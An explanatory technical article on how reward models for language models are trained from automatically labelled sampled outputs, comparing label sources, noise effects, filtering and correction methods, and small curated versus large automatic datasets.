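# Data Quality and Data Volume in Training Reward Models from Sampled Outputs

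## How reward models are trained from sampled outputs

A reward model is a neural network, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers want a way to tell right answers from wrong ones because language models state both in much the same confident tone, and most questions people ask them come without an answer key. In best-of-N selection, developers sample N answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as the reward. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

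Both uses require accurate scores, and their accuracy depends on the training data. Developers usually produce this data by sampling many answers to each prompt from a language model, called the generator, and labeling every answer, often without a person reading any of them. These labels are cheap enough that hundreds of thousands are easy to get, but a much smaller curated dataset, whose examples somebody chose or checked by a stated procedure, may train a better model.

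### The recipe

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave the recipe its standard form. They worked at OpenAI with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems by human writers, 7,500 of them for training. They went about it like this:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the written solutions for two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). This is the generator.
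2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, with enough randomness that the solutions differ.
3. Label each solution correct if its final answer matches the key, and incorrect otherwise.
4. Train a second model, the "verifier", for one epoch to predict the label.

The 7,500 problems yielded 750,000 labelled solutions. At test time, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem.

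Some of the details matter for any later argument about data. The generator got only two epochs because longer training made its samples too alike. The verifier brought no benefit when the training set was small, which Cobbe and colleagues put down to overfitting: the model memorised correct answers faster than it learned what correct reasoning looks like. Selection also got worse beyond about 400 samples per problem, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier. (The idea of ranking samples was slightly older. Nichols and colleagues had used it in 2020 for collaborative storytelling, with crowd workers' preferences as the training signal.)

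Later work follows the same basic steps. It takes prompts, draws G samples for each, labels them, trains a reward model on the labels, and uses that model to select or reinforce outputs. The labels can come from an answer check, unit tests, repeated completions or another model, all of which count as automatic. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) labels entire coding-agent sessions by running tests on the resulting code. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) draws 16 samples per problem in each of three rounds and retrains the generator between rounds so that its mistakes become harder to spot. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as a loop in which a better reward model improves the generator, which then supplies better data.

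For example, a team might sample 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and use an answer check to label all 16,000. Each problem has a pass rate p, the probability that a new sample from the generator passes. The team can't observe p directly, but if 12 of the 16 answers to a problem pass, the observed pass rate of 0.75 is an estimate of it.

### Whole answers, steps and written verdicts

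The 2021 verifier was an outcome reward model, meaning one trained on a single label for each whole answer. Training data for this kind of model is the easiest to collect, but the labels are coarse. A failing label on a twelve-step solution doesn't show which step went wrong, and a solution that reaches the right number by luck still gets a passing label.

A process reward model learns from a label for each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong one. They ranked whole solutions by multiplying the step probabilities together, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is right. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.08. The product also penalizes long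 solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67. Human step labels are expensive, so the common substitute is the Monte Carlo step label, which records how often the generator reaches the right final answer when it finishes the solution many times from a given step.

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to check a solution line by line and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle, and the solution applies the discount to a single $10. A conventional outcome reward model scored this wrong solution at 0.999, while the generative verifier found the missing $10 and scored it at 0.0015. This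 is a chosen example, but the generative verifier also did better on average. On GSM8K, selection with the generative verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, ahead of the conventional models.

These designs overlap. *ScalePRM* (2025) covers three output formats for the same kind of generative model: a single verdict on the final answer, a verdict on each step, and a written rationale before each step's verdict. How fine the labels are and whether the model writes out its reasoning are separate decisions.

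### Two losses

A loss is the quantity that training pushes down. For labels on single answers the usual choice is cross-entropy. Let z be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let r(x, y) be the model's score for answer y to prompt x, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on one answer is

$$-\left[\,z \log r(x,y) + (1-z)\log(1-r(x,y))\,\right].$$

With cross-entropy, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer passed and 2.30 if it failed, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A process reward model can be trained with the same formula applied to each step. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, and reported that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

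The other loss needs preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. With y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

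Here r can be any real number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which r is the model's output at the last token of the answer and the outputs at earlier tokens are unused. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the better answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the worse one leads by 2. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change it. A single Bradley-Terry score is therefore not a probability, and converting it to one requires a calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

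Pass and fail labels are easy to convert into pairs. Hosseini and colleagues match correct answers to a problem with incorrect answers to the same problem, and train on these pairs with a loss of this form. If k of the 16 answers in the hypothetical example pass, there are k(16 − k) possible pairs. An even split gives 64 pairs, a single failure gives 15, and there are none when all 16 pass or all 16 fail.

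### Measuring the result

The most direct measure of a reward model is best-of-N accuracy. For each test problem, the generator produces N answers and the reward model scores them. The accuracy is the share of problems where the top-scoring answer is correct. Picking answers at random would be expected to match the generator's average pass rate, and no reward model can exceed the share of problems where at least one of the N answers is correct.

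Repeating the draw many times is slow and noisy, so Hosseini and colleagues give an exact formula. Take M answers to a problem, sort them by score from the top, and let α_i be 1 if the answer at rank i (counting from 0) is correct. Then

$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{N}}\sum_{i=0}^{M-N}\binom{M-i-1}{N-1}\,\alpha_i .$$

Each term counts the groups of N answers in which the answer at rank i is the highest-ranked. With four answers and N = 2, there are six groups. The first-ranked answer is the highest in three of them, the second in two, and the third in one. If only the second and third answers are correct, best-of-2 accuracy is (2 + 1)/6 = 3/6.

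Best-of-N depends only on which answer ranks first, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, so two further measures cover the rest of the ranking. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen passing answer outscores a randomly chosen failing one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Testers often pool answers to all prompts before computing it, which lets a model raise its AUC just by recognising which prompts are easy. Calibration error measures how far scores differ from actual pass rates. To compute it, testers group the answers by score, take the gap in each group between the average score and the share that passed, and average the gaps, weighting by group size. If a group's scores average 0.9 but only 60% of its answers pass, its gap is 0.3.

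Two of Shum and colleagues' early reward models improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUC differed by 0.095 and one had about three times the calibration error of the other. When the models were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the better-calibrated one gave steady progress and the other led to collapse. Because this single pair differed in both AUC and calibration, it can't show which difference caused the collapse, but it does show that best-of-N alone can miss important differences between reward models.

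Process reward models are usually tested on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, at least three experts agreed on the earliest wrong step or agreed that there was none. A process reward model scores each step but does not identify the first error, so the tester needs a rule for finding it from the scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error (a) and the accuracy on solutions without one (b): 2ab/(a + b). A model that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0.

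*RewardBench* (2024) tests general-purpose reward models on chat, reasoning and safety. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and accuracy is the share of items where the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one right answer among four, which lowers guessing to 25%, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. These accuracies are a disputable guide to how useful a reward model will be in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original benchmark correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark track best-of-N results well, but that a high score is not enough for reinforcement learning, where results can drop sharply if the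 reward model comes from a different model family than the model being trained.

### Right labels and informative labels

Suppose the team with 1,000 problems samples 16 answers to each. All 16 pass on 350 problems, all 16 fail on 250, and the other 400 have mixed results, with as many passes as failures across the 400. That makes 8,800 passes and 7,200 failures in total. People who call such a dataset "high quality" can mean two different things.

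Data quality can mean that the labels are right. ProcessBench reports that experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K problems, 18.8% of those to the competition problems in the MATH dataset and 51.8% of those to the Olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so a newer generator may have a different rate. At the MATH rate, about 1,650 of the team's 8,800 passing solutions would be flawed. Their labels are accurate as records of the final answer, but they are errors as training targets for a model that should recognise sound reasoning.

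Data quality can also mean that the examples are informative. Of the 16,000 labels, 9,600 belong to the 600 uniform-outcome prompts, whose samples all pass or all fail. These prompts cannot supply a pair of a passing and a failing answer to the same prompt, so every such pair comes from the 400 mixed-outcome prompts.

A problem can have correct labels without having a useful mix of right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also true. If a problem is so easy that all 16 sampled answers pass, the labels can all be correct and still teach a reward model almost nothing about telling right answers from wrong ones. A problem with eight passes and eight fails can look ideal even though the split might come from an answer check that accepts 1/2 and rejects 0.5, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn to prefer fractions. Removing prompts whose samples all pass or all fail leaves this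 second problem in the dataset, and correcting the answer check doesn't make the easy problem more informative.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* for software tasks, where hidden tests decide the reward. A task's pass rate shows whether it yields any reward, but not whether that reward is correct. The two faults can occur together, since most of the tasks that their model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes. Observed pass rate is a natural filter because it can be calculated from the existing samples, while finding a wrong label requires rechecking the answer, the test or the key.

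## Errors in automatic labels and what they cost

Labels from answer checks, unit tests, repeated completions and model judges usually match an expert's judgment of the answer. But these methods make different kinds of errors, and the kind of error matters at least as much as the error rate.

### How each kind of label goes wrong

Answer checks mostly err by passing solutions with flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers were right. They found four kinds of flaws: missing steps, logical errors such as unjustified assumptions, miscalculations, and misread concepts. In one solution, the model assumed without justification that an unknown function had f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(1/2) = −1. In another, it calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when the sum is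 about 3.847.

These flaws become more common as problems get harder. On OlympiadBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 32.2% of the solutions with right answers, between their figures for MATH and Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for every generator they used. Wang and colleagues found that the rate also depends on the generator. It was higher for a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters than for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Drawing more samples and keeping the best did not close the gap between the accuracy measured by the answer check and the accuracy found by human readers.

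Catching these flaws automatically is hard. None of the models that Wang and colleagues tested as detectors did well, including GPT-4o, though all of them date from 2024. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaw types from 680 answers to 170 problems, and human experts then decided whether each answer was a false positive and which type it fitted.

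Monte Carlo step labels have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the model that writes the completions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) proposed two versions, both based on K completions from a given step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right final answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise. The team used K = 8 to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

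Let q be the completing model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. The hard label is then positive with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K .$$

Extra completions reduce labeling errors on correct steps but increase them on wrong steps. If the completing model repairs a wrong step one time in ten, the step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight, and almost always with 64. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the model succeeds from there only one time in twenty, the step gets a negative label 66% of the time with eight completions.

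Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time at K = 4, and accuracy fell as K rose further, which they attributed to false positives. The 86% overstates accuracy for the dataset as a whole, because the completing model in this check had 70 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter model labelled the training data, and GSM8K is the easier of the two problem sources. The completing model's labels were also noticeably less accurate when its own training data left out the questions being tested.

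In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic labels from seven completing models with human labels on steps from MATH problems and found agreement of only 61% to 66.5%. Larger models did not always produce better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong one.

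Unit tests can be too weak or too strict. If the tests for a sorting function never include a list with repeated values, a function that deletes duplicates will pass. If a test compares an error message word for word, a correct program with different wording will fail, and sometimes every sample for a task fails this way. Weak tests do more damage as a developer draws more samples, because each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work on code by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, in which true accuracy fell as more computing went into sampling with flawed verifiers.

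Model judges read the reasoning itself, so in principle they can catch errors that an answer check misses. The experiments in *ScalePRM* suggest that they do this less well when they are also given the reference answer. Seeing the answer focused the judge on the outcome, so it passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and failed sound steps when the final answer was wrong. Reward models trained on those labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.5 for models trained on labels made without the answer, by majority vote over 16 separate checks of each step.

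The voting experiment also gives a rough idea of what kind of mistakes the judge makes. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves. A single check by the judge matched their labels on 76% of the steps, and the majority vote matched on 89%. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority vote of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that most of the errors left after voting are on steps that the judge usually gets wrong, and more votes from the same judge can't fix those.

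### Random errors and systematic errors

Here, label errors are random if every example is equally likely to be mislabeled, and systematic if some kinds of answer are mislabeled more often than others. The effect of random errors is easy to calculate.

Let s be +1 for a sound answer and −1 for a flawed one. Let f be some property that a reward model could use as a clue, such as whether the solution checks its result, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. The strength of the clue is the average of f·s, written c. Now flip each label with probability e. The average of f times the noisy label becomes

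$$(1-e)\,c + e\,(-c) = (1-2e)\,c .$$

So random flips at rate e shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e. The reward model has to pick this smaller signal out of sampling noise. Each product f·s is either +1 or −1, so for a weak clue its variance is close to 1, and the average over n labels has a variance of about 1/n with or without the flips. The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

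$$n\,(1-2e)^2\,c^2 ,$$

which is what n(1 − 2e)² clean labels would give. At an error rate of 10%, a label is worth 0.64 of a clean one. At 30% it is worth 0.16, and at 50% nothing.

In an example with invented error rates, 860,000 automatic labels have 30% errors and 264,000 careful ones have 5%. The large set is worth 860,000 × 0.4² = 137,600 clean labels. The small set is worth 264,000 × 0.9² = 213,840, about one and a half times as much with less than a third of the labels. To match it, the large set would need about 1.34 million labels or an error rate of 25%.

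This estimate overstates the value of noisy labels. When the clue is strong, clean labels have very little variance, so noisy ones do comparatively worse than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that the reward model averages over its labels, but a large network can memorise the wrong ones. Still, random noise moves the scores closer together without changing their order, so enough data will eventually recover the right ranking. With 30% of labels flipped at random, an answer whose true chance of being sound is 0.9 would score 0.66, and one at 0.1 would score 0.34.

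More data is not guaranteed to correct systematic errors. Suppose that only 40% of the solutions that skip a justification are sound, but the answer check passes 90% of them. A model trained on 1,000 such solutions learns a pass probability of 0.90, give or take 0.01, and one trained on 100,000 learns 0.90, give or take 0.001. The extra 99,000 labels make the estimate more precise, but it is still far above the 40% that are sound. If careful solutions pass the same check only 85% of the time, say because they tend to come from harder problems, the model will learn to score them below solutions that skip a justification, and more data will make it do so more reliably.

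### The Qwen team's comparison

The dataset sizes in the example above come from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team used them to compare three ways of labelling steps. The team had first collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and labelled every step with eight completions. Process reward models trained on this data were no better at picking among eight answers than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

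They then trained process reward models with 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Two had Monte Carlo labels: the public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set of their own. The third had the same problems and solutions as their own set, but a prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each step. The fourth was PRM800K, the human-labelled data from Lightman and colleagues. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks.

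| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The model trained on the smallest dataset, the human-labeled PRM800K, scored ten points higher on ProcessBench than the next best model. The two middle rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ, and there the judge's labels produced a score 6.4 points higher than labels from Monte Carlo estimation. The lead of the human data is harder to interpret because PRM800K has not only better labels but also different solutions to different problems, and Lightman and colleagues did not choose those solutions at random.

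Results varied sharply with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo data scored an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH it scored only 19.8 against 44.3, even though all the human labels came from MATH problems. A completing model that often fails on hard problems even after a correct step would explain this reversal fairly well, and more easily than a single flip rate would. Consistent with this, the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo data approved only 54.4% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions. By contrast, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data approved 95.0% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones.

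### Why best-of-8 gave a different order

When ranked by best-of-8 accuracy, the human labels drop from first place to third and the team's Monte Carlo labels rank first, mainly because best-of-8 counts final answers. A reward model gets full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and it can lose credit if it marks that solution down and picks one with a wrong answer instead. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of a right final answer, so best-of-8 tests exactly what models trained on those labels were trained to predict.

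Zhang and colleagues checked this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but contain a wrong step. Averaged over the four sources of problems, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of solutions, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. Best-of-8 accuracy does not measure this difference, because it counts any solution with a right answer as correct.

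They also checked which step in each solution got the lowest score. For several public process reward models, it was the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Such a model works largely as an outcome reward model.

The rule for combining step scores also affects the results. The comparison used the product of the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did. But a Monte Carlo score is already a prediction of the final result from that step onward, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty many times. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels did better when only the last score was used, while models trained on the other two kinds of label did better with the product or the minimum. Using the product therefore probably lowered the Monte Carlo models' results, though one of them still ranked first.

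The best-of-8 ranking deserves little weight, because only 1.6 points separate the four models. The team's Monte Carlo data led the human data, but about two-thirds of that lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9 for the Monte Carlo data and 37.1 for the human data. All four models also scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.

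### Keeping only the labels that agree

The judge and the completing model produce labels in very different ways, so a solution's label is more likely to be right when they agree. Zhang and colleagues use this in consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels place the first error at the same step or both show no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, a model trained on these solutions clearly beat one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering barely changed best-of-8 accuracy.

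Discarding the examples on which two labellers disagree can make the remaining data more useful than the full set labelled by either one. Suppose the labellers give yes-or-no labels with independent error rates of 30% and 20%. Both are right 56% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time, so the filter keeps 62% of the data, and the error rate among the labels it keeps is 6/62, or just under 10%. By the earlier formula, 860,000 labels from the first labeller are equivalent to 137,600 clean ones and those from the second to 309,600, while the filtered set is equivalent to about 347,000. This gain depends on the errors being independent. If the second labeller's mistakes all fall on examples that the first also gets wrong, the filter keeps 90% of the data, and 22% of what it keeps is wrong.

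*Athena* (2025), which deals with problems that include images, keeps a step label only if a weak completing model and a strong one both produce it. The reasoning is that a hard label depends on the completing model's ability and the number of completions as well as on the step, so a label both models produce more likely reflects the step itself. This removes the need for a judge, but both models can still give a step the same wrong label, most obviously when both repair an easy mistake in it.

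Consensus filtering also gave hard labels an advantage over soft labels. Soft labels are more detailed, since they record the share of successes, such as three in eight, rather than only whether there was at least one. Peiyi Wang and colleagues had found no substantial difference between the resulting reward models, and Zhang and colleagues again saw little difference with 3 million Monte Carlo solutions. After consensus filtering cut that set to 1.5 million, hard labels were substantially better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8.

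Their explanation is that heavy noise had hidden the difference. A step is either correct or incorrect, but a soft label gives a correct step a value below 1 whenever the completing model might make a mistake later. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 0.5, the soft label has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

They also tried stricter hard labels, calling a step correct only if more than one, two or up to seven of the eight completions succeeded. Results got worse each time they raised the threshold. The formula for hard labels implies that a stricter rule rejects more of the wrong steps that the completing model repaired, but also more correct steps on hard problems. The second effect seems to have outweighed the first.

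The released 7-billion-parameter model, built with consensus filtering and hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, finally ahead of majority voting. The judge that helped filter its data scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find errors. The trained model's higher score suggests that the Monte Carlo labels helped, even though they were the worst labels in the earlier comparison. A developer today could also start from a far better judge, since o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench.

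### Correcting labels instead of discarding them

Consensus filtering is wasteful because it discards at least half of the solutions after they have been labelled, and labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions. Two later groups tried to repair Monte Carlo labels so that more of the labelled solutions could be used.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, began by comparing Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. With two different completing models, the Monte Carlo labels were wrong about the location of the first error, or about whether there was one, in 51.8% and 56.2% of the solutions. The 86% accuracy from *Math-Shepherd* was for single steps on easy problems, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. If each of six steps had an independent 86% chance of a correct label, all six would be correct only 40% of the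 time.

The errors followed a pattern. Labels that placed the first error too early clustered on problems where the completing model had a low pass rate. For the stronger of two models that they examined closely, labels that placed it too late clustered on problems with a high pass rate, where the model could recover from a mistake and carry on. So the pass rate on the whole problem helps to predict what is wrong with the step labels. SCAN uses it in three ways:

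1. It labels steps only on problems with a high enough pass rate. Solutions that pass on such problems go into the training set as fully correct, with no step labelling, so all the completions go to solutions that failed.
2. It divides a step's success rate by the pass rate on the whole problem, with a ceiling of 1. If the completing model solves a problem half the time from scratch and succeeds in 3 of 8 completions from some step, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75.
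3. It applies these adjusted soft labels only near the predicted first error, starting two steps before it. Earlier steps keep hard labels.

The first measure filters problems, so SCAN is only partly a correction method. On ProcessBench solutions, the whole procedure reduced the error rates to 29.4% and 19.1%. A reward model trained on 101,000 solutions labelled entirely by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 for human labels. With 197,000 solutions and two more completing models, the F1 rose to 59.1.

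Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model when prompted to find errors, so the gain does not show what the correction adds to ordinary Monte Carlo labels. A better test is their comparison of the two kinds of label after consensus filtering with QwQ-32B as judge. From 100,000 solutions, uncorrected Monte Carlo labels gave an F1 of 52.5 and SCAN's labels gave 60.8, so correction and filtering evidently work well together.

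Although the better SCAN model tied with the model trained on human labels, it approved far fewer of the fully correct solutions, 47.8% against 87.3% on OlympiadBench and 53.1% against 86.3% on Omni-MATH. It tied because it found more of the errors, but a reward model that rejects about half of all correct work on hard problems would be awkward to use in reinforcement learning. In a sample of 60 errors, the SCAN model caught 15 of 20 miscalculations but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

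Xie and colleagues addressed wrong steps that the completing model later repairs. For every completion that reaches the right answer, a 7-billion-parameter judge checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, that completion no longer counts in the step's favour. After each round of training, the reward model scores its own training steps, and its score replaces the label wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds.

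With 128,000 solutions, plain Monte Carlo labels gave a ProcessBench F1 of 30.4. Discounting the repaired completions raised it to 44.3, and the rounds of relabelling raised it to 57.4. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The model trained on plain Monte Carlo labels scored this step at 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it at 35.8. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting at 75.8%.

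The first of these gains shows why the kind of error matters. For the completing model that labelled the training data, discounting repaired completions raised label accuracy on human-labelled steps only from 66.5% to 69.3%. Under the random-flip formula, that would be equivalent to having 37% more data, which seems too little to explain a gain of almost 14 points in F1. The gain makes more sense if the method removed a systematic error. The relabelling rounds may miss such errors, because they change a label only when the model disagrees with it. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model will learn the mistake and those labels will stay unchanged.

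Both corrected datasets still fall well short of the 73.5 that consensus filtering reached. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to data size, since the Qwen team had 1.5 million solutions. Ding and colleagues credit the judge, which can identify the exact step where the reasoning fails. In their own combined experiment, SCAN's labels with a judge added still reached only 60.8 from 100,000 solutions. This is some evidence that size explains the gap, but the experiment used a different judge, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

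SCAN cannot detect some errors. It treats every step as correct in passing solutions to easier problems, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it misses wrong steps in those solutions. It also does not help when the reference answer is wrong. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to the training data, performance dropped significantly, and they suspect that many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

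## Small curated datasets compared with large automatic ones

People who say that a small, careful dataset is better than a large automatic one cite several results, including the Qwen team's comparison, in which the smallest dataset, labelled by humans, was best for locating errors. In most of these cases, including the Qwen team's, several things also differed besides the size of the dataset and the care taken over it.

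### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose that a reward model trained on 10,000 carefully checked answers beats one trained on 500,000 automatically labelled answers. The checking deserves the credit only if five other things were the same:

- **Base model.** A stronger starting model may need far fewer examples.
- **Type of label.** A label on every step carries more information than one label on the whole answer, so counting answers understates how much data a step-labelled set contains.
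- **Prompts.** One set may cover topics that the other leaves out.
- **Compute.** This includes the number of training updates and also how much text the reward model writes before each verdict.
- **Test.** A dataset that resembles the test has an advantage that has nothing to do with careful labelling.

Even then, the comparison needs a third training run, on a random subset of the large dataset with as many examples as the small one. Let F be the score after training on the full set, R the score with the random subset and C the score with the chosen subset. Then

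$$C - F = (C - R) - (F - R).$$

The first bracket is the gain from choosing the examples, and the second is the gain from the extra volume. Without R, a tie between the chosen subset and the full set could mean either that the choice was excellent or that almost any subset would have matched the full set.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, made all three runs. They started from 565,000 solutions to problems with images, whose 3.17 million steps carry hard Monte Carlo labels based on 16 completions each. Their selection rule uses only the success rates already stored with the data. If a share p of a solution's steps have positive labels, and completions from those positive steps succeed at an average rate R₊, the solution's selection score is

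$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)\,R_{+}.$$

The first factor favours solutions with both right and wrong steps, and the second favours positive labels that many completions support. A solution with six positive steps out of eight scores 0.19 if its average success rate is 0.8, but 0.02 if the rate is 0.1. A solution with no wrong steps can't score above 0.05.

They trained two base models and measured F1 on VisualProcessBench, which has human labels on each step:

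| Share of the data | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, chosen | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

With 10% of the data, the InternVL model scored 2.6 points higher when trained on selected solutions than on a random subset. With the full set, it scored 2.3 points higher than with the random subset, so the selected 10% beat the full set by 0.3 points. The Qwen model gained 2.6 points over the random subset from the selected 10% and 3.6 from the full set, and selected data matched the full set only at 25%.

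The InternVL result is best treated as a tie. Changing the constant in the selection rule from 0.05 to 0.02 or 0.08 lowered the selected quarter's score by 0.6 points, which is more than its lead over the full set. Random subsets also sometimes did worse when they grew, which suggests how noisy the scores are. Still, matching the full set with a tenth of the data greatly reduces the data needed, and extra training doesn't explain the result, since the small set got 110 training updates and the full set got 1,100. So little data may be enough partly because only 7.7% of the solutions have both positive and negative steps, so a selected tenth can include most of them.

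Li and colleagues also used the InternVL-based reward models for best-of-16 selection on four benchmarks. The model trained on the full set averaged 37.0%, no better than the one trained on a random quarter (37.1%). The one trained on the chosen quarter averaged 38.4%.

All the labels in this experiment were automatic, so it tests the choice of examples, not the value of human checking. The better-known results are usually cited as evidence for both, but they control fewer variables.

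### "Let's Verify Step by Step"

The oldest of these results is from the main experiment of Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. They trained a process reward model on 75,000 human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems, and an outcome reward model on 100 randomly drawn solutions to each problem, labelled by an answer check. They described the second dataset as an order of magnitude larger. Both models started from GPT-4.

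The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It clearly beat the outcome reward model, which was only slightly better than majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. It also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where best-of-100 accuracy was 72.9% for the process reward model, 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

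The test can't explain this result, because best-of-N counts final answers and so, if anything, favoured the outcome reward model.

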